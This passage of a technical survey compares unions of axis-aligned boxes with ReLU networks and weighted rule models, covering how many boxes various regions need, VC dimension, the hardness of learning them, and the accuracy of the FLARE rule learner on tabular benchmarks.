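
| True boundary | Decision tree | NEWRON with steps | Logistic regression | Ordinary neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted line, x₁ = x₂ | 97.7 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 |
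| Parallel to the axes ("xor") | 99.2 | 100 | 53.2 | 100 |
| Circle | 98.8 | 96.8 | 52.4 | 99.2 |

The tree and the step network have to approximate the slanted line with a staircase, but they lose only one or two points. This is an easy task with two features, and the results do not show how the loss grows with more.

### The regions of a ReLU network

Within one pattern of active and inactive units, a ReLU network's score is a linear function of the input. The conditions for the pattern are also linear, so the inputs that satisfy them form a polytope, a convex and possibly unbounded region with flat sides. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) sets out this description in detail. Requiring the score to be at least 0 adds one more linear condition. The positive region is therefore a finite union of polytopes, one for each pattern that contains positive inputs.

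For networks with one hidden layer, Pan and Srikumar (2016), in *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks*, write the positive region as an OR of ANDs. Each condition in it is a half-space. As an illustration, the score ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) is at least 0 exactly when

- x₂ ≤ 0, OR
- x₁ ≥ 0 AND x₂ ≤ x₁.

This has the same logical form as a union of boxes, except that the last condition compares two features. Pan and Srikumar also prove that n hidden units can produce a polytope with 2ⁿ − 1 sides. Ten units can produce one with 1,023 sides, whereas a box over ten features has at most 20.

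### Building a box from ReLU units

A ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent any single box exactly. For a box with limits l and u, let

s(x) = −[ReLU(l₁ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − u₁) + … + ReLU(l_d − x_d) + ReLU(x_d − u_d)].

Each ReLU measures how far the input violates one limit, and is 0 if the input respects it. No term in the bracket can be negative, so s(x) is at least 0 only when every term is 0, which means the input is in the box. Two hidden units per feature, or 2d in total, are enough, and an infinite limit needs no unit. Daniel and Yeung use the same sum to turn cubes into neural networks.

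Outside the box, the bracket is the sum of the violations over all features. For box A, s is −1 at (3, 1) and −2 at (3, 3). The threshold has to be exactly 0. At any higher threshold no input is positive, because s never exceeds 0. At a threshold of −0.5 the region grows into an octagon, with slanted edges near the corners of the box. The input (2.4, 1) becomes positive, but (2.4, 2.4) does not, because its violations add up to 0.8. A small change in one weight during training can therefore turn an exact box into a region that is no longer a box.

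### The max–min form

A union needs an OR, which adding up the scores of several boxes does not provide. Daniel and Yeung suggest summing 1 minus the total violation over all the boxes of a class. With A and B, the input (0, 1) lies in A but gets a total of 0, because A contributes 1 and B contributes −1. The input (2, 2.1) lies outside each box by only 0.1, so it gets 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. No threshold on the total can accept the first input and reject the second. Daniel and Yeung also divide the violations by a small length to sharpen the boundary, but this does not solve the problem.

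Taking a maximum over the boxes does. Cunha and Valle give the following score for boxes k = 1, …, K:

g(x) = max over k of [ min over j of min(x_j − l_kj, u_kj − x_j) ].

The inner part is the smallest of the box's slacks, as in the box neuron, so it is at least 0 exactly when the input lies in the box. The outer maximum is at least 0 exactly when the input lies in at least one box. In the running example, g is 1 at (1, 1), 0 at (2, 1) on the shared face, and −1 at (5, 1).

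ReLU units can compute both the maximum and the minimum of two numbers, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). The network can carry a number a unchanged through a layer as ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a), as in Wurm's example. Repeated comparisons of pairs then give g exactly. Each box has 2d limits, so K boxes take 2dK − 1 comparisons. Every finite union of boxes that include their faces is therefore the positive region of some ReLU network. However, even a ReLU network with a single hidden unit can have a positive region that boxes cannot form. For example, the score −ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is at least 0 exactly on the half-plane x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

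Every ReLU network's score also has a max–min form, because it is a continuous piecewise linear function, and *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions* proves that every such function is a maximum of minima of linear functions. Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, present an algorithm that lists a ReLU network's polytopes and their linear functions. If the list has a certain property, the max–min form follows easily from it.

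Boxes differ from ReLU networks in the linear functions they use. Each linear function for a box involves a single feature with a slope of 1 or −1, which can be restrictive. *Training Deep Morphological Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (2025) shows that certain networks of maxima and minima can reproduce a weighted sum of features only if the weights are non-negative and add up to at most 1, so they cannot reproduce even x₁ + x₂.

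Slanted boundaries can still appear if a model compares the scores of several classes instead of testing membership. Suppose one class has the box [0, 1] × [0, 1], another has [2, 3] × [2, 3], and each input goes to the class with the higher g. The input (1.7, 1.2) scores −0.7 for the first class and −0.8 for the second, so it goes to the first. The input (1.8, 1.3) scores −0.8 and −0.7, so it goes to the second. The boundary between the two boxes is the line x₁ + x₂ = 3. A network that assigns inputs to the nearest box may therefore have decision regions that no finite union of boxes can match, even though it stores only boxes.

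### Steps and slopes

The output of a union of boxes jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. A ReLU network's score is continuous, so it can only approximate this jump with a steep slope. Pan and Srikumar do this with two ReLU units that make the score rise over a narrow interval, and the weights grow as the interval shrinks. Villani and Schoots (2023), in *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, have the same problem when they rewrite deep networks as networks with three hidden layers. Their method uses infinite weights to switch linear functions on and off exactly at the edges of polytopes.

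These difficulties disappear if the network only has to predict the right class. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width but a limited total size of weights. No such network can approximate the 0-or-1 output of a box to arbitrary accuracy. But Kumar constructs a smooth score with finite total weight that equals 1 inside the box and is less than 1 outside, so thresholding the score at 1 recovers the box exactly.

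Kumar also trained ReLU networks to recognise a five-feature box that fills about 60% of the unit cube. Half the sum of the squared weights, a measure of complexity, rose from 24 with 8 hidden units to 375 with 256. Kumar interprets this as a trade-off between a close fit and a simple score.

A network with piecewise constant output can have regions that are not boxes. Wu and Xiu (2018), in *An Explicit Neural Network Construction for Piecewise Constant Function Approximation*, build a network of step units that gives every input the value of the nearest training example. The boundaries between its regions lie halfway between examples and can have any angle.

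The output of a union of boxes is constant on each side of its boundary, so its gradient with respect to the input is 0 everywhere off the boundary, and a search for counterexamples that follows the gradient gets no guidance. A zero gradient does not make the classifier robust, since an input 0.001 inside an outer face has a zero gradient and a robust radius of at most 0.001. The max–min score g is more useful for such a search because it decreases towards the nearest face of the box that determines it, but the sum s is flat throughout the box even though it comes from an ordinary ReLU network.

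### Rescaling a feature

Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars turns the condition "income at least 20,000" into "income at least 20". Every box becomes another box containing the same inputs. The same is true of any transformation that preserves the order of a feature's values. For example, a base-10 logarithm turns the original condition into "log income at least 4.3".

ReLU networks can also handle this change of units, by multiplying the first-layer weights on income by 1,000. But a logarithm bends slanted lines. For example, the boundary "income equals 500 times age" is straight in the original units and becomes a curve if only income is replaced by its logarithm. No ReLU network can represent that curve exactly.

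Rescaling the features does not change which regions boxes can form, but it may affect training. HyperNN's soft boxes use one temperature for all the features, so a change of units makes some faces sharper or softer than others. Simpson's limit on the average side length and the value of g also depend on the units, although the sign of g does not.

### Rotating the features

A rotation replaces each feature with a weighted sum of the original ones. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the half-plane x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 into a limit on one new feature, so a single box can represent it. The same rotation turns box A into a diamond, which no finite union of boxes can match. A ReLU network can undo any rotation in its first layer, so rotation doesn't change which regions it can represent.

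Experiments on tabular data, where each column is a separate quantity such as age or weight, show the effect on the accuracy of tree-based models. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) reports that tree-based models did better than neural networks on the original features but worse after random rotations. In *TabPFN* (2022), the tree-based method LightGBM lost most of its predictive accuracy after random rotations, while a standard neural network was unaffected. The tree-based models add up the outputs of many trees, so the size of the effect may differ for an OR of boxes.

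The first of these studies attributes the trees' advantage to the meaning of the individual features. A box or a tree can ignore a useless feature by setting no limits on it. After a rotation, each new feature may mix useful and useless ones, so the model can no longer ignore the useless ones separately. Standard neural networks train the same way whether or not the features are rotated, so they cannot benefit from the original axes. *Back To The Roots* (2023) applies this reasoning to physics data, where the original features have a physical meaning.

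A suitable rotation can also help. Before fitting their cubes, Daniel and Yeung used principal component analysis to rotate the axes so that they follow the directions in which the data vary most. Their method then classified about 95% of new iris flowers correctly using only two of the rotated features. The neural networks in their comparison averaged 73%, but the results varied so much between runs that poor training probably explains much of the difference. After the rotation, each box limits weighted sums of petal and sepal measurements, so it is no longer a rule about single measurements.

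## How many boxes a region needs

Boxes can approximate a slanted boundary as closely as desired, but the number needed rises steeply with the number of features. With yes-or-no features, some rules that a ReLU network computes with a handful of units need exponentially many boxes. Regions that depend on only a few thresholds need few boxes, although those boxes may still be hard for an algorithm to find.

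### A diagonal boundary

A staircase of N boxes that stays inside the half-plane x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 misses 1/(2N) of the unit square. The error halves if the square is split into N columns of equal width and each column has a box that reaches from the bottom edge to the height of the line at the column's centre. In the left half of each column, the box misses a small triangle below the line, and in the right half it covers an equal triangle above the line. The two short sides of each triangle are 1/(2N) long, so its area is 1/(8N²), and the 2N triangles add up to 1/(4N). Ten boxes leave an error of 2.5% of the square, and 250 boxes leave 0.1%.

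A flatter line needs fewer boxes. If the line falls by only 0.1 across the square, the triangles are a tenth as tall, and 25 boxes are enough for an error of 0.1%.

Boxes that overlap or have unequal widths cannot do much better on the diagonal. In a grid of points with spacing δ over the square, the points in the last positive diagonal row all have the same coordinate sum, which is at most 1 and more than 1 − δ. Suppose one box contains two of these points, P and Q. Since their sums are equal, Q is larger than P in one feature and smaller in the other. Increasing P by one grid step in the feature where Q is larger gives a point whose coordinates lie between those of P and Q, so the box contains it too. Its sum is greater than 1, so it is a false positive. The same argument applies to Q with the features swapped, so any box that contains two points of the row also contains a false positive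 next to each.

The row has about 1/δ points. If the union's total error is ε, for an average position of the grid the errors affect at most 2ε/δ² of these points, because a false positive has at most two neighbours in the row. With δ = 4ε, the row has about 1/(4ε) points and the errors affect at most half of them. Each unaffected point needs its own box, so the union has at least about 1/(8ε) boxes. The columns use 1/(4ε) boxes, at most about twice the minimum. For an error of 0.1%, the union needs at least about 125 boxes.

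### More than two features

With d features, the half-space x₁ + … + x_d ≤ d/2 covers half of the unit cube. Dividing each of the first d − 1 features into n equal intervals gives nᵈ⁻¹ columns. Each column gets one box, which stops at the boundary's height at the column's centre. The error is again proportional to 1/n. With three features it is at most 1/(3n), so an error of 1% takes at most 34² = 1,156 boxes, compared with 25 for two features.

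For a fixed number of features d, the number of boxes needed to approximate the half-space with error ε grows on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ⁻¹ as ε shrinks. The grid argument gives a lower bound of the same order, because the last positive layer of the grid has on the order of (1/δ)ᵈ⁻¹ points. Halving the error doubles the number of boxes with two features and multiplies it by 2⁹ = 512 with ten. A single linear unit represents the half-space exactly for any d.

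Features outside the weighted sum don't add to the number of boxes. A boundary that combines three features out of a hundred needs as many boxes as one in three dimensions, because the boxes need no limits on the other 97. The calculation also measures error by volume, so if few actual inputs fall near the boundary, a much coarser staircase may classify nearly all of them correctly.

### Parity and majority

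Atıcı and Servedio, in *Learning Unions of ω(1)-Dimensional Rectangles*, point out that on yes-or-no features a union of s boxes is a DNF with s terms, meaning an OR of s ANDs. The DNF size of a region is the smallest number of terms that describes it exactly, so it is also the smallest number of boxes needed to form the region.

The parity region contains the inputs with an odd number of 1s. If a box leaves some feature free to be 0 or 1, flipping that feature gives another input in the same box and changes whether the number of 1s is odd, so the box can't lie entirely inside the region. Each box in the region must therefore fix all d features and so contains a single input. Half of the 2ᵈ inputs have an odd number of 1s, so parity needs exactly 2ᵈ⁻¹ boxes, or 512 for ten features. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this classical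 bound.

No region needs more boxes than parity does. Hirahara (2017) notes this in *A Duality Between Depth-Three Formulas and Approximation by Depth-Two* for the equivalent problem with AND and OR exchanged. Inputs that differ only in the last feature form 2ᵈ⁻¹ pairs, and one box is enough for the positive inputs in each pair, so any region can be covered with 2ᵈ⁻¹ boxes, the number parity needs.

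The majority region, for odd d, contains the inputs with at least m = (d + 1)/2 ones. If a box contains two different inputs with exactly m ones, it leaves free every feature in which they differ, so it also contains the input that has a 1 only where both of them do. That input has fewer than m ones, so it is outside the region. Each input with exactly m ones therefore needs its own box, and there are C(d, m) such inputs, the number of ways to choose m features out of d. This many boxes are also enough, because the region is covered by using one box for each choice of m features, which requires those features to be 1 and leaves the rest free. With 11 features, majority needs C(11, 6) = 462 boxes.

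A single threshold unit computes majority by checking whether x₁ + … + x_d ≥ m. Parity takes d ReLU units in one hidden layer. If s is the number of 1s, the zigzag

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − …

with d terms is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. At s = 3, for example, it is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1.

| Features | Boxes for parity | ReLU units for parity | Boxes for majority | Threshold units for majority |
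|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 11 | 1,024 | 11 | 462 | 1 |
| 21 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 352,716 | 1 |

The gap in the other direction is much smaller, since a ReLU network can reproduce K boxes with about 2dK comparisons.

Describing the other class sometimes takes fewer boxes. Suppose a machine has ten pairs of components and works as long as at least one component in each pair works. It fails if both components in some pair are broken, so ten boxes describe failure. Describing "works" takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boxes, one for each way of choosing a working component from every pair. Fewer are not enough, by the same argument as for majority. If one box contained two different inputs with exactly one working component per pair, it would also contain an input with a completely broken pair. For parity and majority, both classes need the same number of boxes, because swapping 0 and 1 in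 one feature (for parity) or in all of them (for majority) turns the negative region into the positive one.

### Allowing some errors

Both counts above are for exact representation. A classifier that may misclassify some inputs can use far fewer boxes. For example, a classifier can approximate parity on ten features by splitting them into two groups of five and answering "positive" if either group contains an odd number of 1s. Each group has 16 odd patterns, and each pattern takes one box, so the classifier needs 32 boxes instead of 512. It classifies every odd input correctly, because exactly one of the two groups is odd. It is wrong only when both groups are odd, which happens for a quarter of all inputs.

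Higher accuracy still requires many boxes. Hirahara reports bounds by Blais and Tan on the number of terms needed to compute parity with an error of at most ε. Their upper bound is about 2^((1−2ε)d), and their lower bound is (½ − ε)·2^(d(1−2ε)/(1+2ε)). With d = 20 features and an error of 12.5%, the smallest possible number of terms is between 1,536 and 32,768, whereas exact parity takes 524,288. For any fixed error below one half, the number of boxes grows exponentially with d.

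Approximating majority takes far fewer boxes than computing it exactly. Amano (2009), in *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority*, credits O'Donnell and Wimmer with proving that, for any fixed error between 0 and ½, the smallest DNF has a size exponential in √d, not in d. Random boxes show how this is possible. Suppose there are 101 features and 710 boxes, each of which requires ten randomly drawn features to be 1, with repeats allowed. An input with 60 ones has a (60/101)¹⁰ chance, or about 0.55%, of being in a given box, and a 98% chance of being in at least one. For an input with 41 ones, the chance of being in at least one box is only 8%. Most mistakes occur on inputs with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Averaged over all inputs, the expected accuracy is about 73%, so at least one set of 710 boxes is at least that accurate. Computing majority exactly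 with 101 features would take about 2 × 10²⁹ boxes.

The savings depend partly on how sensitive the class is to single features. A region's total influence is the sum, over all features, of the probability that redrawing that feature's value at random changes the class. When 0 and 1 are equally likely, the total influence is d/2 for parity but only about 0.4·√d for majority. *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (Filmus and Minzer, 2026) states Friedgut's junta theorem, which guarantees that a region with total influence at most K agrees, on all but a fraction ε of the inputs, with a region that depends on at most 2^(O(K/ε)) features, where the O stands for an unspecified constant factor. This limit does not depend on d, so the number of boxes need not grow with d, but the guarantee is very loose.

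The theorem fails when 1s are rare. For example, an alarm that goes off if any of 1,000 sensors is triggered, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, has small total influence but depends on all the sensors. It still has a simple description, with one box for each sensor and one condition in each box. Friedgut conjectured in 1999 that every monotone region with low total influence is close to a union of boxes with few conditions each. Monotone means that changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a positive input negative. Liu and Meng (2026) proved the conjecture in *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation*. Filmus and Minzer reduced the number of conditions per box to 2^(O(K/ε)), which is the best possible up to the constant in the exponent. These results limit the number of conditions in each box but not the number of boxes, and the alarm needs 1,000 boxes.

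Most regions have no such structure. Hirahara also reports Blais and Tan's result that a random yes-or-no function needs on the order of 2ᵈ/d terms, even if the DNF may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs. Approximating an average function therefore takes nearly as many terms as representing parity exactly.

### Regions with few thresholds

Useful classification rules may be far from random. Vardi (2026) points out in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* that if the class depends on only κ yes-or-no features, 2^κ boxes are enough. The pairing argument halves this bound to 2^(κ−1). Neither bound depends on the total number of features.

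Numerical features work the same way. Suppose a diagnosis depends on three blood measurements, each divided by two thresholds into "low", "normal" and "high". This gives 3³ = 27 cells, some of which make up the positive region. For each of the nine combinations of two measurements, the positive cells along the third form at most two separate runs ("low" and "high", for example), and one box can cover each run. So 18 boxes are always enough, even if the data contain a hundred other features. If a decision tree defines the region, each leaf is a box, so the region needs at most as many boxes as the tree has positive leaves.

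The number of boxes a region needs therefore depends on whether the class changes at fixed values of single features or of sums and counts.

### How much data the boxes need

The number of boxes also affects how many training examples a learner needs. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a family of regions is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the family shatters, meaning that for every way of labelling the points positive or negative, some region in the family contains exactly the positive ones. When the VC dimension is finite, the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy is roughly proportional to it, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

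The VC dimension of a single box over d features is 2d, a result that *VC-dimension of generalized progressions in some nonabelian groups* (2025) credits to Wenocur and Dudley. With two features, a box can shatter the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each point is the extreme one in its direction, so moving one side of the box can include or exclude it without affecting the others. Boxes cannot shatter any five points in the plane. A leftmost, a rightmost, a lowest and a highest point make up at most four of the five, and any box that contains them contains all five, so no box can contain only those points. The same argument shows that boxes cannot shatter 2d + 1 points with d features.

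A single box has a VC dimension of 2d and a half-space has one of d + 1, so by this measure a box is nearly twice as flexible when d is large. Unions of boxes are more flexible still. Stadtländer, Horváth and Wrobel (2021), in *Learning Weakly Convex Sets in Metric Spaces*, quote an upper bound of 2Dk·log(3k) on the VC dimension of unions of k regions from a family with VC dimension D. For boxes D is 2d, so the bound is 4dk·log(3k). With the logarithm taken to base 2, unions of five boxes over ten features have a VC dimension of at most about 780. It is at least 2dk = 100, because five boxes placed far apart can each shatter their own 20 points.

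With one feature, the lower figure is correct. Eleftheriou, Papadopoulos and Westhead (2025), in *Exact VC-Dimensions of Certain Geometric Set Systems*, note that unions of k intervals have a VC dimension of exactly 2k. With four or more features, the logarithm is unavoidable. Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa (2018) prove this for unions of half-spaces in *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension*. They take a set of on the order of dk·log k points and, for any chosen subset, build k boxes that pick it out. They then replace each box with a half-space that contains the same points. The first step also proves the bound for boxes.

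When the VC dimension is small, a modest amount of data is enough to determine a good union of boxes, but computing that union may still be slow.

### Why finding a small set of boxes is hard

Given labelled examples, a natural goal is to find the smallest set of boxes that contains every positive example and no negative one. Stadtländer and colleagues note that if the boxes may overlap, this problem is NP-complete even with two features. Each box affects which positives the other boxes still have to cover, so the best single box may not belong to the smallest set.

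A greedy algorithm gives a partial remedy when there are few features. It repeatedly chooses the box that covers the most remaining positives without including a negative. If k boxes can cover all the positives, one of them covers at least 1/k of whatever remains, so each greedy choice covers at least that share. If five boxes are enough for 1,000 positive examples, at most 1,000 × 0.8³¹ ≈ 0.99 examples remain after 31 steps, so the greedy algorithm needs at most 31 boxes. However, each step has to search every box whose limits are values of positive examples, and there are about 2.5 × 10¹¹ of these for two features and 10⁵⁷ for ten. PRIM also finds its boxes one at a time, but it avoids this search by peeling, which loses the guarantee.

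Finding the fewest boxes is easier when the boxes must be a minimum distance apart. Stadtländer and colleagues start with a separate box around each positive example and repeatedly merge boxes that are too close together. This finds a consistent set with the fewest boxes in polynomial time, but the set cannot describe two rules that touch or overlap.

In the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, a learner receives random examples and must, with high probability, return a classifier with a small error, whatever the distribution of the inputs. The classifier need not be minimal. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) reports that even under these looser requirements, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn DNFs if its answer must itself be a DNF, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all problems in NP. The result holds even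 if the learner may also ask for the labels of inputs of its choice.

Allowing the learner to return any kind of classifier, such as a neural network, does not remove the difficulty. Vardi assumes that the "learning with errors" problem, in which an algorithm must tell slightly noisy linear equations from random ones, takes nearly exponential time. Much of modern encryption relies on this problem being hard. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every yes-or-no function that depends on only log₂ d of the d features. With 1,000 features, such a function depends on about ten of them and needs at most 512 boxes, but nobody knows how to find those boxes efficiently. Trying every set of ten features would mean checking about 2.6 × 10²³ sets.

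Vardi also describes an earlier result by Daniely and Vardi that DNFs are hard to learn even if the number of terms grows arbitrarily slowly with the number of features. That result relies on a different cryptographic assumption.

These are worst-case results over all input distributions and all target regions. If their assumptions are true, they rule out a general guarantee that gradient descent on soft boxes will succeed, though it may still succeed on a particular data set.

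### What a learner can achieve by asking questions

Learning becomes easier when the learner can make queries as well as see random examples. In a membership query, the learner chooses an input and receives its label. In an equivalence query, it proposes a classifier and receives a counterexample if the classifier is wrong anywhere. Atıcı and Servedio summarise the main results for inputs on a finite grid. All the algorithms below run in time polynomial in the number of features and the number of boxes.

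| Boxes to learn | What the learner may use | Result by |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | Equivalence queries | Maass and Warmuth |
| On the order of log d | Both kinds of query | Beimel and Kushilevitz |
| Any number, all disjoint | Both kinds of query | Beimel and Kushilevitz |
| Any number, with limits on a fixed number of features each | Equivalence queries | Beimel and Kushilevitz |
| Any number, on yes-or-no features | Membership queries, with error measured over uniformly random inputs | Jackson |

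Jackson's algorithm, the Harmonic Sieve, places the fewest restrictions on the number and form of the boxes, but it returns a majority vote of many parity functions rather than boxes. The vote predicts well, but each parity function may take exponentially many boxes to write out. Jackson's version for numerical features also becomes slow when each feature has many possible values. Atıcı and Servedio remove this problem for boxes that limit only a few features.

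The membership queries are a strong requirement. In medicine, for example, a learner cannot invent a patient and ask for the diagnosis. According to *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), random examples alone are enough to learn DNFs when the inputs come from a "smoothed" product distribution, in which the features are independent and their probabilities have been slightly perturbed at random.

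*Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (Black, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) studies how many labels a learner must request to determine the labels of n unlabelled inputs, each with d features. There are k classes, and the inputs of each class are exactly those inside one box. If several inputs have the same label, every other input inside their bounding box must have it too, so the learner doesn't need to request labels for the others.

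A simple algorithm repeatedly queries the label of a random input whose label is still unknown. Consider the inputs of one class in random order. The algorithm queries the t-th input only if it lies outside the bounding box of the earlier ones, so it must be the lowest or highest so far in some feature. At most 2d of the first t inputs can be extreme in this way, so the algorithm queries the t-th input with probability at most 2d/t. Summing over all inputs and classes gives on the order of kd·log(n/kd) queries. Black and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general if the boxes may overlap, even though no input lies in an overlap.

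Disjoint boxes can be easier to learn because a single limit on one feature always separates two of them. The learner only has to find that feature and limit, which takes on the order of d + log n questions. For a million inputs with 100 features, ignoring constant factors, this is about 120 questions, compared with about 2,500 for two overlapping boxes. For any fixed number of disjoint boxes, Black and colleagues' method saves at least a factor of log d. If the boxes are the leaves of a decision tree of fixed size, on the order of d + log n questions are again enough. But with 2ᵈ or more boxes, disjointness no longer reduces the number of questions by more than a constant factor.

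These savings do not carry over to a union-of-boxes classifier, in which many boxes share the label "positive". Black and colleagues point out that a decision tree with only two labels can require a number of questions proportional to n. For example, if a single positive input lies in its own narrow box among a long row of negatives, the learner may have to ask about nearly every input to find it. Two positive labels also no longer determine the labels of the inputs between them, because the two may lie in different boxes.

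## Joining boxes by OR or by weighted vote

The box counts in the previous section apply to classifiers that join their boxes by OR. A model can instead give each box a weight and add up the weights of the boxes that contain the input. A few one-feature rules can then replace hundreds of boxes joined by OR, and the most accurate models for tabular data combine boxes this way. The drawback is that a decision usually depends on many boxes.

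### Adding up points

An additive box model gives each class a score

s(x) = b + w₁·T₁(x) + … + w_R·T_R(x).

Here T_r(x) is 1 if box r contains the input x and 0 otherwise, w_r is the number of points (possibly negative) that box r adds to the score when it contains x, and b is a starting score called the bias. Each class has its own bias and points, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score is enough, and the model predicts "positive" when that score is above 0.

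An OR is the special case of a weighted vote in which every box is worth 1 point and the bias is −½, so being in one box is always enough for a positive score. Random forests are additive box models too, and so are boosted trees, in which each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. In both, each leaf of a tree is a box that adds its own value to the score.

With hard boxes, a weighted vote cannot form any region that an OR cannot, because its score, like a decision forest's, is constant on each cell of a grid. The vote does change how many boxes the model needs and how its answers can be explained. In an OR, any box that contains the input fully explains a positive answer, but in a vote other boxes can cancel that box's weight, so a complete explanation has to list every box that contains the input.

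### What the vote saves

Majority is the clearest example of a function that needs fewer boxes with a weighted vote than with an OR. With 11 binary features, each of the 11 rules "x_i = 1" adds 1 point, and the bias is −5.5. An input with six ones scores 0.5 and an input with five scores −0.5, so the vote needs 11 one-condition rules, while an OR needs 462 boxes.

The same idea works for slanted boundaries. Take ten features between 0 and 1 and the half-space x₁ + … + x₁₀ ≥ 5. Each feature gets the 99 rules x_i ≥ 0.01, x_i ≥ 0.02, …, x_i ≥ 0.99, worth 0.01 points each. With a suitable bias, the total is within 0.05 of the sum of the features minus 5. These 990 rules can misclassify only inputs whose sum is within 0.05 of 5, which make up about 4% of the cube. An OR that divides nine of the features into columns 0.01 wide, with one box per column, would take 100⁹ = 10¹⁸ boxes.

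*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) uses a data set about balance scales that is a small example of the difference. Each case gives a weight and a distance from the centre for both sides, all whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the scale tips towards the side where weight times distance is larger. Of the 625 possible cases, 49 balance. Changing one number in a balanced case always tips the scale, so any box containing two balanced cases would also contain unbalanced ones. An OR therefore needs 49 boxes for the "balanced" class alone.

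A vote can handle all three classes with 16 one-feature rules, because logarithms turn the products into sums. For example, the rule "left weight = 4" gives log 4 points to "left" and −log 4 to "right". A value of 1 needs no rule, since log 1 = 0. The score for "left" is the logarithm of the ratio of the left product to the right product, and the score for "right" is its negative. A constant score of 0.03 for "balanced" wins only when the products are equal.

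Voting helps much less with parity. If a vote computes parity on d features, its total score over inputs with an odd number of 1s must exceed its total over inputs with an even number. A rule that leaves some feature free contains equally many odd and even inputs, so it adds the same amount to both totals, as does the bias. At least one rule must therefore limit all d features.

An extension of this argument shows that the number of rules still grows exponentially. Each feature is independently fixed at 0, fixed at 1 or left free, with probability ⅓ each. The vote must still separate odd from even inputs among those that remain, so some rule must limit every free feature and agree with the fixed ones. A given rule passes this test for any one feature with probability ⅔, whether or not it limits that feature. It passes for all d features with probability (⅔)ᵈ, so the vote needs at least (3/2)ᵈ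 rules, counting the bias as one. With 21 features, that is 4,988 rules, while a ReLU network needs 21 units.

### How FLARE works

FLARE, the classifier in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026), uses the additive formula with soft rules. It divides each numerical feature into seven ranges, such as "young" and "young adult". Between two neighbouring ranges, the truth of one falls steadily from 1 to 0 while the truth of the other rises from 0 to 1. A condition covers one range or several adjacent ones ("young or younger"), and the truth of a rule is the product of the truths of its conditions.

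At the start of training, about 46% of a feature's values lie on a ramp, because its seven flat parts and six ramps each hold the same share of the training examples. Gradient descent then moves the limits. Soft rules can also form regions that hard boxes cannot. If two one-feature rules have ramps from 0 to 1 and are each worth 1 point, added to a bias of −1, the score in the unit square is x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the boundary is exactly the slanted line x₁ + x₂ = 1.

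The choice of conditions, by contrast, is discrete. Only the gradient calculation treats it as a smooth mixture of candidates, as with a straight-through operator. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez instead trained on the smooth mixture and made the choices discrete afterwards, the score fell by about eight points.

The full version of FLARE averages eight models, each with 100 one-condition rules and 20 rules of up to three conditions. Because each model's score is a sum, the average is also a single additive model, with about 269 distinct rules in the main experiments. A smaller version, FLARE-explainability, trains one model and ends up with about 33 rules.

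One of the small models predicts whether a person in census data earns more than $50,000. For an unmarried woman of 27 with a master's degree, the score starts at −1.13, which favours the higher income. The census category "not in family" adds 1.79 and being young adds 1.13 × 0.92, while the degree subtracts 0.73. The other rules bring the total to 2.85, so the model predicts the lower income. Without the largest contribution, the score would be 1.06 and the prediction would be the same. A short list of reasons is still often nearly sufficient, since keeping only the ten largest contributions lowered the full version's performance by an average of 0.32 points on two-class data sets and 2.44 on those with more classes.

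### FLARE's accuracy

The main test used 42 data sets of 500 to 67,557 examples each from OpenML-CC18, a standard collection. It measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. All methods had the same budget for tuning their settings.

FLARE scored 77.67, which is 7.69 to 12.38 points more than seven other rule learners, about the same as random forests, and 1.00 to 1.11 points less than three boosted-tree libraries. The seven rule learners are weak baselines, since logistic regression scored higher than any of them, at 73.72. RuleFit, an older method that also adds up weighted rules, is not among the seven and scored 3.27 points less than FLARE.

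On the 38 classification tasks of TabArena, a newer benchmark, FLARE again ranked ahead of the other rule learners and level with random forests, but boosted trees had a clearer lead. On two-class tasks, boosted trees had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.841 to 0.850, against 0.825 for FLARE. This area is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. CatBoost, the strongest of the boosted trees, had lower error than FLARE on all 38 tasks.

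### Where the accuracy comes from

To find out which parts matter, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez built FLARE step by step on the 42 data sets, with default settings. A single model with 100 one-condition rules scored 73.62. Twenty rules with two conditions each added 0.44, which was not statistically significant. Averaging eight models added 2.42, and smaller changes brought the score to 77.24. So on these data sets, most of the accuracy comes from adding up the effects of single features.

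They also kept the rules found by each of four published learners and fitted new weights by logistic regression. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random rules. The table gives macro-F1 with default settings.

| Learner | How it combines rules | As published | Own rules, new weights | Random rules, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
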